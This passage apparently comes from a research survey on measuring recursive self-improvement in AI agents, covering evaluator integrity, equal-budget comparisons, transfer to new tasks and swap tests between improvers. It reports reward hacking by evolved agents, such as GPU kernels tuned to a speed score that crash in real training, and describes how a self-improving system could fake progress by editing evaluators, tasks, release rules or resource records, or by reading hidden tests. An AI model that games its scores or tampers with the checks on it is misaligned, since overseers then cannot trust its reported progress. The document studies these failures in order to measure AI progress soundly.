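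The gain in paper writing is much larger, but it was measured only by model reviewers, one of which came from the same search. Without that reviewer, the acceptance rates are 42.0% and 25.7%, so the advantage falls from 1.78 times to 1.64 times. The remaining reviewers may still share a bias, and one of them accepted AI-written papers up to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates, but it was 80% accurate on real papers, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search.

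In the proof results, the best prover's lead over a human-built pipeline for Olympiad problems depends on one of the three graders, which had evolved alongside the prover. The prover scores 4.33 to the pipeline's 4.07 with all three graders, but 4.03 to 4.08 without that one. The averages imply that this grader scored the prover almost 0.9 points higher than the pipeline, while the other two scored it slightly lower on average. The higher score may be justified, since this grader agreed with human graders more often than competing graders did. However, the search had selected the prover partly for scoring well with this grader, so its marks are weak evidence for this prover. The test had only 20 problems, so differences of this size could also be chance. Without that grader, the prover still leads the fixed-evaluator search, which scores 3.60, although the prover's own search used about four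 times as many tokens.

The fixed examples keep the evaluators comparable, but Chen and colleagues point out that they do not keep the work being marked comparable. Human accept-or-reject decisions on papers are also imperfect, and an evaluator that matches them perfectly will repeat their mistakes. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their final panels included no human experts.

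### What the system must not be able to write

*MetaRSI / RSI2* is stricter and prevents the system from modifying the evaluator, the held-out tasks, the rule for releasing a new version, or the record of resources used. Each restriction blocks a different way to fake progress. A system that could edit the tasks could make them easier, and one that could edit the release rule could lower the required score. If it could edit the record, it could use twice the resources and report the old figure. The loop's own verifier may change to cover more kinds of work, but only between evaluations by the sealed evaluator.

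Besides write protection, evaluator integrity requires that the system cannot read the audit or train on it, and that scores mean the same thing in every generation. A coding agent that can read the hidden tests can raise its score without editing them. In Wang's experiment, the agents' containers did not hide the held-out task until round 74.

These rules are easy to follow when a program can mark the work. *MetaRSI / RSI2* counts 55 working improvement loops across 22 fields, and 53 are in fields where the check is a test or exact answer, a simulation, or the reproduction of a known result. Economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy have almost no loops, although models do about as well on knowledge tests in these subjects as in many fields that have them. Practical work in these five fields has no answer key, so experts must judge it against a rubric.

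An independent audit in such a field is possible but takes a lot of work. If three lawyers each mark 100 memos from each of two generations of a system, one comparison requires 600 readings. Their standards may also change from one year to the next, so they would need to mark old and new memos together, without knowing which is which, and reread some of the old ones whenever a new generation arrives.

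## What does "equal resources" mean?

An independent audit can confirm that a system got better without showing why. If the final agent uses four times as much computing per task as the first one did, the extra computing may explain the whole gain. Researchers therefore try to compare systems at equal resources. "Equal resources" can refer to three comparisons, which Chen and colleagues separate because each supports a different claim.

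| Budget | What it covers | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Running budget | What a finished system spends on each task | The final system is better, and not merely more expensive to run |
| Search or training budget | What a method spends on finding improvements | The loop finds improvements more efficiently than other methods do |
| Total cost | All of the above, plus evaluation, data, failed candidates and human work | The loop is worth running |

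### An example in dollars

Suppose the original coding agent makes one attempt at each bug, at $0.50 per bug, and fixes 40 of 100 audit bugs (the figures are invented). The loop produces a new agent that fixes 52. The new agent writes four patches for each bug and submits one that passes the project's own tests, so it costs $2.00 per bug.

A fair baseline is best-of-N sampling, in which the original agent makes N attempts at each task and a selection rule picks one. With four attempts and the same tests to choose among them, the original agent also costs $2.00 per bug.

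| System | Cost per bug | Bugs fixed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, one attempt | $0.50 | 40 |
| Original agent, best of four | $2.00 | 50 |
| Agent produced by the loop | $2.00 | 52 |

Ten of the 12 extra fixes come from making four attempts, which the company could have done without any loop. At an equal running budget, the new agent fixes only two more bugs than the old one, a difference that could easily be chance.

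The company also has to recover what it spent developing the new agent. Say it spent $5,000: $3,000 on scoring 30 proposals, $300 on writing them, $450 on the audit and $1,250 on engineers who repaired the harness. If each fixed bug is worth $50, the new agent earns $1 more per bug than best-of-four, so the company needs 5,000 bugs to recover its money. If it had compared the new agent only with the single-attempt version, it would have expected to recover the money after about 1,100 bugs.

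### How much of a gain is extra computing?

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, make this comparison for methods that evolve an agent's harness while its model stays fixed. They give the original harness the same running budget as the evolved one, for example by taking a majority vote over ten attempts. The rise in score is the part of the gain that extra computing explains. In the example above, it would be 10 of the 12 points, or 83%. They also disable any shortcuts they find that work only on the benchmark, and count the resulting drop in score as overfitting. The rest of the gain is an upper bound on general improvement, because they may have missed some shortcuts.

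Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the tasks used for the search. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computing explained 14%. Neither explained the remaining 32%. The share explained by extra computing varied greatly between benchmarks. On CREATE, which rewards models for producing a large and varied set of good answers, it was 49%, 75% and 100% for the three gains. For the other 18 gains, it averaged about 4%.

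These percentages concern the finished agents and leave out the cost of the search that produced them.

### Why equal numbers of proposals are not enough

Giving two searches the same number of proposals doesn't guarantee equal resources, because one proposal can cost much more than another. In the dollar example, scoring a proposal on 100 practice bugs costs $50 if the agent makes one attempt per bug and $200 if it makes four. If the loop switched to four attempts after its 20th proposal, scoring all 30 would cost $3,000. A rival search that stayed at one attempt would spend $1,500 on 30 proposals, and could score 60 for $3,000.

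Improvers also differ in how many tokens they use per proposal. One that reads the full record of every failure uses many more than one that reads only the last error message.

No single unit removes all these differences. Equal numbers of tokens can cost different amounts if the models are priced differently, and a token count omits the computing used to train a model or run a simulation. The same amount of computing can take an hour on many processors or a month on a few. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to name the quantity they matched, as Weco did when it gave every version of AIDE² the same budget in dollars.

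### Rival uses of the same budget

Comparing a loop with best-of-N sampling tests whether the loop does better than simple repetition. Comparing it with a larger search by the original system, in which later attempts can build on earlier ones, tests whether revising the system works better than revising its answers. Researchers can also run a fixed improver on the same budget to test whether letting the improver change helped. Chen and colleagues accept any of these as a matched comparison, though only 37% of the 90 studies in their census report one.

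The choice of rival can decide the result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared four methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Each method had five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts, as in best-of-N.
- Sequential refinement gives each new attempt a summary of the previous one.
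- Harness evolution revises one harness for all the tasks.
- Harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task.

In one experiment the agents had no tests and had to rely on their own judgement. In the other, each task's tests showed whether an attempt had succeeded. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three models.

| Method | Without tests, one final answer | With tests, any of five attempts |
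|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Harness evolution did worse than both parallel sampling and sequential refinement in both experiments. Without tests, it also did slightly worse than a single attempt with the original harness, which solved 68.2% of tasks. Harness scaling beat sequential refinement in the experiment without tests and parallel sampling in the one with tests, so a study that compared it with only the weaker of those two methods could have reported a win in either experiment. Some of these gaps are small, given that one task is worth about 1.1 percentage points.

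Wang and colleagues also report a wider gap with tests, 82.0% to 69.7%, but that comparison is less fair because the parallel sampling figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts passed, while the evolved harness figure counts only one attempt.

An evolved harness can be reused on thousands of tasks after a single search, whereas best-of-five needs five attempts on every task. This could make five attempts per task a harsh standard for harness evolution, but only if the evolved harness helps with new tasks. On 34 tasks that the search had not used, the original and evolved harnesses both solved 63.2% on average.

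Revising the harness worked much better in long games. In 25 visual games from ARC-AGI-3, agents have to discover the rules. With a limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored an average of 77.5 with harness scaling, compared with 43.3 for sequential refinement with a fixed harness. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. On five EdgeBench games with a 12-hour limit, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4. The time limit is stricter because it includes the hours spent revising the harness, while the action limit does not restrict the tokens an agent uses to write itself new tools.

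Repetition also has diminishing returns, so a loop that does worse than repetition at five attempts might do better at 100. In their survey, Chen, Wang and Qu describe an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computing to answer a question. The largest gain was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the original budget.

### Two comparisons at equal compute and equal tokens

Among the studies that claim a better improver, Chen and colleagues list two that compare a new system with an existing search program on the same budget. The new system performed better in both.

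Kim and colleagues found that their system, Metaⁿ, outperformed OpenEvolve, an open-source program that uses language models to evolve code, when both had the same amount of compute. According to *Dalek* (2026), which describes a system for building agents, Metaⁿ repeatedly applies one fixed operation until the result converges. Because that operation never changes, the result is evidence that Metaⁿ searches more efficiently, but not that it gets better at making improvements.

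*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares its system, HADA, with LLaMEA, another system in which a language model designs algorithms. HADA did better when both used the same number of tokens. It designs algorithms that search for the best value of a mathematical function. A task agent edits the algorithm's code, while a "hyper agent" edits both the task agent's instructions and its own. Both agents use DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the main run lasted 100 steps.

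HADA's final algorithm also did well when every algorithm had the same running budget of 10,000 evaluations per test function. It averaged 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means finding the best possible value. The simple algorithm it started from averaged 0.883, and the best rival designed by people averaged 0.894.

The token comparison leaves out the computing HADA uses to train a small neural network for every candidate algorithm. HADA also differs from LLaMEA in several ways, so the win does not show how much the hyper agent's changes to itself contributed.

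### Resources that are easy to miss

Two runs can have the same stated budget even though one receives help that nobody counted, such as a stronger model making the improvements. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the harness of a tiny Qwen model for ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every task in the search set without ever calling the Qwen model. It contained a table of the usual locations of 47 kinds of object, along with fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them.

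Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus already had information about the benchmark, which carried over into the evolved harnesses. Matching the running budget would not reveal such a transfer, because the new harness uses less computing than the old one. An ordinary held-out test would not reveal it either, because the evolved harnesses also solved nearly all the test tasks, including types that the search had never used.

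*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the target model for every role in its own loop. The paper also distinguishes between amplifying what a model can already do and bringing in new knowledge. A coding agent amplifies its existing ability when it trains on its own best fixes, but imports some of a larger model's ability when it trains on that model's fixes. Either can improve the agent, but an imported gain is weaker evidence that the agent could keep improving without the larger model. Researchers can test whether it could by repeating the run with the agent's own model in place of the larger one.

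Ready-made solutions are another hidden resource. The method that Wang and colleagues used for harness evolution normally includes an agent that looks for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. They switched this agent off so that any gain had to come from the loop. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in SwarmRSI, a system of scientific research agents. The SwarmRSI experiment compared agents that inherited earlier research with agents that started from nothing, on a matched budget. But the inherited material included parts of solutions that could be reused on the new tasks, so the agents that received it could do better without being better at research.

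Human work is also easy to leave out. In the 123-round robot experiment, a budget that counted only tokens would have missed all the human repairs to the harness. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists other things to count for each candidate that a robot tries: robot time, resetting the scene, human supervision and wear on the hardware. Hardware wear, such as a worn gripper, remains after the software is restored to an earlier version.

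### The objection from speed and scale

An equal-compute test could miss some of the systems people have most reason to fear. Suppose an AI system never finds a better method of improving itself, but earns enough money to rent ten times as many computers. It would show no gain at equal compute. But if research sped up in proportion, the system could do a year's research in about five weeks.

The reply is that the test measures only one of two things that determine the speed of progress:

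improvement per month = improvement per unit of compute × units of compute used per month

An equal-compute test measures improvement per unit of compute, which rises when methods get better. Total compute rises when someone buys or rents more computers. Either increase could make a system dangerous, so a risk assessment has to measure both. It should measure them separately because they call for different responses. Restricting access to chips would slow a system that depends on buying more of them, but would do less to stop one that keeps finding ways to need fewer. AI companies are adding computers while also trying to improve their methods, so their overall pace of progress cannot show how much each contributes.

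A faster system may or may not count as improved, depending on why it is faster and which resource is held equal. If a system rewrites its software to produce tokens twice as fast on the same chips, it shows no gain at equal tokens but a clear gain at equal compute. If it is faster only because it has more chips, it shows no gain on either measure.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar separation in a mathematical model of a whole AI research operation. It measures capability by the lowest cost of doing fixed tasks to a fixed standard at fixed prices, so a fall in the price of chips does not count as better AI. A separate term represents the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. Halving that delay would double the number of improvement cycles in a year, even if an equal-compute test showed no change in the gain per cycle.

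## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and domains?

An AI system can pass an independent audit at an equal running budget and still have improved only at the kind of task the audit tested. For example, a coding agent that fixes more bugs in web applications may be no better at fixing bugs in databases. A gain transfers if it also appears on tasks or with models that the improvement loop did not use.

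### Steps of transfer

Researchers can test for transfer by changing one of four things.

| What changes | Example for the coding agent | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The data within a task | A fix passes the tests the agent could run, then faces hidden tests for the same bug | The fix suits only the visible tests |
| The task | New bugs of the same kind | The loop learned particular bugs |
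| The domain | Legal research or data analysis | The harness now suits one kind of work |
| The underlying model | The same harness around another company's model | The harness makes up for one model's habits |

New tasks are usually a harder test than new data, and a new domain is harder still. Changing the model is a separate test, since a harness might help another model on familiar tasks but fail on new ones. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses five levels, G0 to G4, to measure how far a gain extends beyond the training conditions. In its tests, the gains of existing methods were inconsistent across levels, so a result at one level is a poor guide to the others.

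Later generations can inherit a change, meaning that they keep it, even if it doesn't transfer to new tasks. For example, if the improver adds a paragraph about date formats to the coding agent's instructions, every later generation inherits it. The paragraph transfers only if it helps with bugs outside the practice set, and it could even do harm by distracting the agent.

A loop can raise its score on the tasks used for selection by collecting facts about them, so a gain on those tasks does not show that the system is better in general. Yet only 60% of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census reported results on tasks not used for selection.

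### The two loops of AIDE²

Weco's AIDE² study, in which one research agent rewrites the code of another, tests all four kinds of transfer. In the inner loop, the agent being rewritten sees a public score as it edits a program. When the agent's dollar budget runs out, it submits one solution, which receives a private score on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average private score across several runs of every task.

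The outer-loop agent reads the code and grades of earlier versions before it rewrites the best one so far. The tasks come from three families: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for hard optimisation problems, and improving the harnesses of other AI agents.

The inner loop started from AIDE₀, a simplified version of an older Weco agent, and used Gemini 3 Flash. Weco's human-built production agent ran the outer loop with Claude Opus 4.7. Srikanth and colleagues chose the cheaper Gemini model for the inner loop because testing a rewrite costs far more than proposing one, and because Gemini did at least as well as more expensive models on the same budgets.

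Over the eight days of the main run, the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, overtaking the human-built agent's 0.749.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade on the hidden data had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on the public score might have kept them. However, the loop used the private grade to choose among 99 rewrites, so that grade cannot serve as an audit.

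### Results on four outside benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the starting agent, two discovered agents and the human-built agent on four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Three contain new tasks of familiar kinds: optimisation problems from programming contests (ALE-Bench), machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) and research codebases to improve (FML-Bench). The fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, is a new domain in which the agent improves a physics-based weather-forecasting program. AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₈₅ are the agents accepted at steps 47 and 85, and the ranges are one standard error.

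| Benchmark | Tasks × runs | Limit per run | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 10 × 10 | $5 | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 22 × 3 | $5 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 18 × 3 | 100 steps | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 1 × 3 | $15 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

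Both discovered agents beat the starting agent on every benchmark, which is good evidence that the gains transfer. But AIDE₈₅ clearly beats the human-built agent only on ALE-Bench, where even the starting agent matched the human-built one. AIDE₈₅ ties with the human-built agent on FML-Bench and leads it by about one standard error on MLE-Bench.

The weather result comes from three runs of a single task. Both discovered agents found the same family of numerical changes in every run, while the other two agents each found a comparable solution in at most one run. The discovered agents were therefore more reliable at finding one good solution, but tests on other scientific programs would be needed to show whether they are also more reliable there.

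The scores do not rise steadily from AIDE₄₇ to AIDE₈₅. One reason is that the grade averages results from very different tasks, so the loop can accept a rewrite that helps with one family of tasks and slightly hurts another. Another reason is noise, since the two agents differ by less than one standard error on every benchmark except ALE-Bench. The last two accepted rewrites raised the grade, but outside the selection tasks they clearly improved results on only one of four benchmarks.

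All these benchmarks measure how well an agent does research tasks. They don't show whether a discovered agent is also better at running the outer loop, and Weco's ignition test did not settle this.

### What the discovered agent changed

AIDE₀ always builds on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its work can descend from one early idea. AIDE₈₅ keeps five approaches going, such as a conservative edit and an aggressive rewrite. It usually chooses among them using a standard formula that weighs past success against how rarely it has tried each one. Every five steps, it also tries to improve its best solution so far using a different approach.

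The other major change concerns memory. AIDE₀ puts the full history of its attempts into each prompt, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary. If at least 15% of its attempts have failed with errors, AIDE₈₅ also includes as many as three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench. Shorter prompts leave more money for further attempts on any task, which may help explain why the gains transfer.

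Some changes had no effect. For example, a rule to avoid solutions with a lucky score never altered which solution the agent chose. AIDE₈₅ also patched one task's scoring script, which had failed on every test case if any single case crashed. The patch was reasonable, but it means that part of the rise in the grade may have come from better scoring instead of a better agent. The outside benchmarks are more convincing because they do not include that task.

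The discovered agents also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving its purpose. The agents wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. Srikanth and colleagues then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted it as reward hacking if a kernel was faster by itself but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup.

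The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. There were only 38 cases, so the rate fell from 21 cases to 12, and AIDE₈₅ beat the human-built agent by three. The measure also counts honest mistakes, since a badly written kernel can crash in training too. Every coding prompt in AIDE₈₅ says that the score will be based on hidden data. This may explain some of the fall, but the study did not test which rewrites caused it.

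### The Mendel Gödel Machine

A loop's large gains on its own tasks can mostly disappear on other tasks. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares two methods by which coding agents rewrite their own harnesses. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an existing method, each rewrite responds to one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task.

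Both methods used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had 200 evaluations and 24 rewrites to improve an agent on 60 Polyglot programming tasks. Liu and colleagues then froze the resulting harnesses and tested them on two other software repair benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Initial agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used for improvement | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
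| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

HGM gained 27.1 points on Polyglot but lost an average of 0.9 points on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. MGM gained 42.4 points on Polyglot, 10.0 on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Point gains are hard to compare across benchmarks, so it also helps to look at the relative drop in failure rate. By this measure, which is not from the paper, MGM's failure rate fell by 86% on Polyglot, 12% on SWE-bench Pro and 23% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

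Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the comparisons between attempts. Their argument is plausible, because a failure that recurs across tasks probably reflects a weakness in the agent, while a single failure may result from an oddity of the task. But the experiments used few independent runs and small sets of tasks. If the SWE-bench Pro set had 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, HGM solved two fewer and MGM six more. Removing either kind of comparison lowered MGM's score on Polyglot, but that experiment does not show whether the comparisons caused the transfer.

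### Constraining the search

*RRSI* tests directly whether constraints on a loop improve transfer. Besides its noise band and cost rule, the method has several features that discourage overfitting:

- **A shrinking edit limit.** Early proposals may combine several changes. Later ones may contain fewer, so it is easier to see which change helped.
- **A record of past proposals.** The improver can see which ideas have already failed. If progress stalls, it has to spend some of its edits on parts of the harness that it has not yet changed.
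- **A check for leaked answers.** Before testing a proposal, a model rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark.
- **Pruning.** The method marks components that have stopped producing gains for removal.

In the main experiment, the loop improved a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then tested the harness on 40 other tasks from the same legal benchmark and on three benchmarks of office and professional work.

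| Version | Tasks used for improvement | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No constraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Constraints on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Constraints on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| All constraints | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

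Without constraints, the loop reached 92.8 on its own tasks but gained only 0.6 points on the other benchmarks. With all the constraints, it gained less on its own tasks but 3.9 points on the other benchmarks. The two versions scored 88.9 and 89.2 on new tasks from the same benchmark, so testing only on those would not have shown this difference. A harness can avoid memorising individual tasks and still adapt to the format and grading of one benchmark.

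The fully constrained harness uses 55% more tokens than the initial one, so extra computation may explain some of its gain. Extra computation cannot explain its advantage over the unconstrained harness, which uses even more tokens. Model judges graded the legal tasks and two of the other benchmarks, so the harness may have improved at scoring well with judges rather than at the tasks. But the method also gained 4.3 points on a benchmark it had not used in engineering design, where simulations or fixed tests grade the work.

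### When feedback keeps improving and outside results stop

Transfer can also fade during a run. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In each round, the system used 3,000 feedback questions to find the model's weaknesses, then created 10,000 training questions to target them. The researchers measured the result on seven outside benchmarks.

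| Round | Errors on feedback questions | Fall, in points | Average on outside benchmarks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6% | – | 30.15 | – |
| 1 | 32.8% | 6.9 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.8% | 6.0 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.3% | 5.4 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

Errors on the feedback questions fell by nearly the same amount each round, while the outside gains shrank to almost nothing. The average after round 1 had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the gain of 0.38 points in the final round could easily be chance. Four of the seven outside scores fell in the final round, though one fell by only 0.15 points. Part of the large first gain may have come from learning how electrocardiogram questions usually work, which a model needs to learn only once.

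The paper's remedy is to use the feedback questions only to suggest what to train on. Each round trains three versions of the model on different mixtures of questions and uses a separate selection set to choose which one to keep. This method finished ahead of two other search strategies, both of which got worse in the third round. The feedback added less than the new training questions did. In round 2, training on new questions in fixed proportions raised the outside average by 2.34 points, while using feedback to set the proportions raised it by 3.01.

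*R² Flow* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that whether a loop keeps making progress can depend on the evidence used to accept changes. In this system, a small model solves tasks by combining skills from a library. Each phase trains the model and then edits the library. One version also used the training reward to choose which edits to keep. Of its 44 edits, 25 raised that reward but lowered a verified score on tasks outside training. Accuracy on six unseen datasets peaked in the third phase and then declined.

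In the main version, where independent verifiers checked whether individual uses of a skill had worked, 33 of 37 edits raised the verified score. Average accuracy on the six unseen datasets rose from 71.2% to 81.0% over eight phases, with only one dip. When the library was frozen, accuracy stayed below 75%, so the edits added at least six points to what training alone achieved.

Much of the system's total advantage came from its human-built design. On the unseen datasets, the underlying model averaged 43.6% by itself and 60.6% inside the system before any training. These datasets, which Zhang and colleagues call out-of-distribution, cover the same four broad areas as the training datasets, such as answering questions and writing code. They therefore differ less from the training tasks than the weather task did in AIDE².

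### Moving a harness to another model

Harness gains often carry over to other models. Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ with three models on a budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench, AIDE₈₅ outscored AIDE₀ with all three. With the cheap Gemini 3 Flash it scored 1858, more than AIDE₀ scored with the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 (1796). Across these ALE-Bench tests, 48 of AIDE₀'s runs stopped early because they reached the limit on how much text the model could read, and they were scored on the best solution found by then. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 they were within one standard error.

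*ModularRSI* (2026) improved a harness with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and then tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The gain was 4.9 points with that model, 3.4 with MiniMax-2.5 and 2.3 with GLM-5.2, so roughly half to two-thirds of it carried over to the other models.

Some tests of this kind change the model but keep the old tasks. When Liu and colleagues moved an MGM harness from Qwen to two DeepSeek models, its advantage over the initial harness grew from 10 points to 17 on one and 30 on the other. But they used the same 60 tasks that had guided the improvement. A harness that contains hints about those tasks could also help a new model, so this result is little evidence of whether the harness overfit to them.

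### Why some loops transfer and others do not

Even on new tasks from the same benchmark, results differ widely. *Raven* (2026) reports gains of up to 15.4 points, with improvements on all seven benchmarks tested. With the harness in *DarwinX* (2026), two strong models each solved three more of 41 new tasks. In their comparison of harness evolution with repeated sampling, Wang and colleagues found changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points with three models.

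One likely reason is that some agents have more room to improve. A new harness fixes some failures and causes new failures on tasks the agent used to complete. Suppose a change fixes 20% of failures and breaks 5% of successes (the numbers are invented). An agent that starts at 40% gains 12 points and loses 2, for a net gain of 10. An agent that starts at 85% gains 3 points and loses 4.25, so the same change makes it worse. *TransHarness* (2026) likewise argues that changes to strong agents have to find overlooked problems while preserving what already works.

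This fits the results of R²Flow, where weaker models gained more. It also makes the gains in AIDE² less surprising, because the run began with a simplified agent. AIDE₀'s prompts had grown to 3 to 14 times the length of the human-built agent's, so the loop's gains came partly from fixing a problem that Weco's engineers had already reduced.

The rule for accepting changes also affects transfer, and the evidence for this is stronger because two of the studies removed a safeguard and measured the effect. Without its constraints on acceptance, RRSI scored 1.0 point higher on its own tasks but 2.6 points lower on other benchmarks. When R²Flow relied on the training reward to judge edits, it lost 3.3 points on familiar datasets and 5.0 on unseen ones. Testing only on familiar tasks would have missed the loss in RRSI and understated it in R²Flow.

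The case for using varied tasks is less certain. AIDE² used three families of tasks to favour general methods over tricks, and *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws every training batch from five benchmarks in different domains. Variety should help, since a trick that works on one benchmark does little to raise the average over five. But Srikanth and colleagues did not run AIDE² on a single family for comparison, and RRSI transferred after improving on only one benchmark in each domain, so variety may be useful but not necessary.

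Another proposed remedy adapts a technique from neural-network training, in which randomly switching off parts of a network can keep it from relying too heavily on any of them. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes SkillEvoReg, which hides random parts of an agent's written instructions while the agent attempts a task. The improver then revises the instructions based on that attempt.

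Agents can also get worse at old tasks as they improve on new ones. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tested agents whose tools, skills and fellow agents changed over time, and found losses of up to 34.7% on what they could do before. Agents that adapted well to new capabilities did not necessarily keep their old ones, so a test of transfer should include the original tasks as well as new ones.

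## How can one show that a later improver is better than an earlier one?

The outside benchmarks showed that AIDE²'s agents had become better at research tasks, but not that they had become better at rewriting research agents. To test the second ability, researchers have to compare the improvers themselves. This is hard because the systems an improver produces also depend on the system it started from.

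### Why one run cannot settle it

In the earlier example, a coding agent's improver rewrites itself after every round. The agent fixes 40 audit bugs at the start, then 46, 50 and 53 after successive rounds. The table has a cell for the gain each improver would produce from each version of the agent, but the run gives only the diagonal cells, where each improver is paired with the version from its own round.

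| Starting agent | Gain with Φ₀ | Gain with Φ₁ | Gain with Φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes 40 | 6 | ? | ? |
| Fixes 46 | ? | 4 | ? |
| Fixes 50 | ? | ? | 3 |

At least two ways of completing the table fit the run. One is to copy the known number across each row, which makes the three improvers equally good and means the gains shrink because the easy bugs run out. Another is to put a 2 under Φ₀ in the second row, which makes Φ₁ twice as good as Φ₀ from that start.

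Chen and colleagues prove a general form of this result. Let g(s, I) be the expected audited gain when improver I works on task system s with a given budget. Suppose the task system and its history determine the improver, so that whenever the loop reaches s, the improver is φ(s). Researchers then observe only g(s, φ(s)), wherever they start the runs. They would see the same data if, on each s, every improver had the same expected gain as φ(s). The difference between two improvers is therefore "not identified", meaning that even unlimited data from such runs cannot determine it.

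The proof depends on this tight link between the task system and the improver. If random edits sometimes paired the same task system with two different improvers, the runs would fill in some of the missing cells. But a loop that edits its improver only through the changes it keeps comes close to meeting the assumption.

Comparing improvers when their task systems had equal scores does not show which is better either. In Chen and colleagues' example, systems A and B both score zero, and any improver gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If a run used an earlier improver on A and a later one on B, the later one would look better by 0.7, even though the two have identical effects. Coding agents could differ in this way. One might score zero because it cannot understand the programming language, and another because it saves every fix in the wrong folder, which a single edit would correct.

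### The swap test

The most direct solution is to fill in a missing cell. In a swap test, researchers take these steps:

1. They save the earlier and the later improver in full, including prompts, memory and model.
2. They make identical copies of one starting system, so that only the improver differs.
3. They let each improver work on its own copy with the same budget.
4. They repeat this with fresh copies, because one successful search may be luck.
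5. They audit the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver has used.

For the coding agent, one could run Φ₀ on the version that fixes 46 bugs and compare its gain with the 4 additional fixes gained from Φ₁.

The result may not hold from other starting points. An improver that has learned to find rare faults may have little advantage when it starts from a crude agent whose faults are all obvious. Chen and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether they are estimating the difference at one starting point or the average difference over a declared set of starting points.

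When one model both does the tasks and proposes the changes, a swap test can also detect a gain that Zhou and colleagues' notation misses. Researchers can have the later model improve a system that still uses the earlier one. Similarly, a coding agent that normally edits its own code can edit a copy of its ancestor.

The evolving-versus-frozen comparison measures whether letting the improver change was worthwhile over the full run. Researchers run the whole loop twice from the same start, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout, then audit the final systems. This does not establish that the last improver beats the first, because the two runs soon contain different task systems. However, the first round in which the improvers differ is a swap test if both runs still have the same task system at that point.

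### Three swap tests

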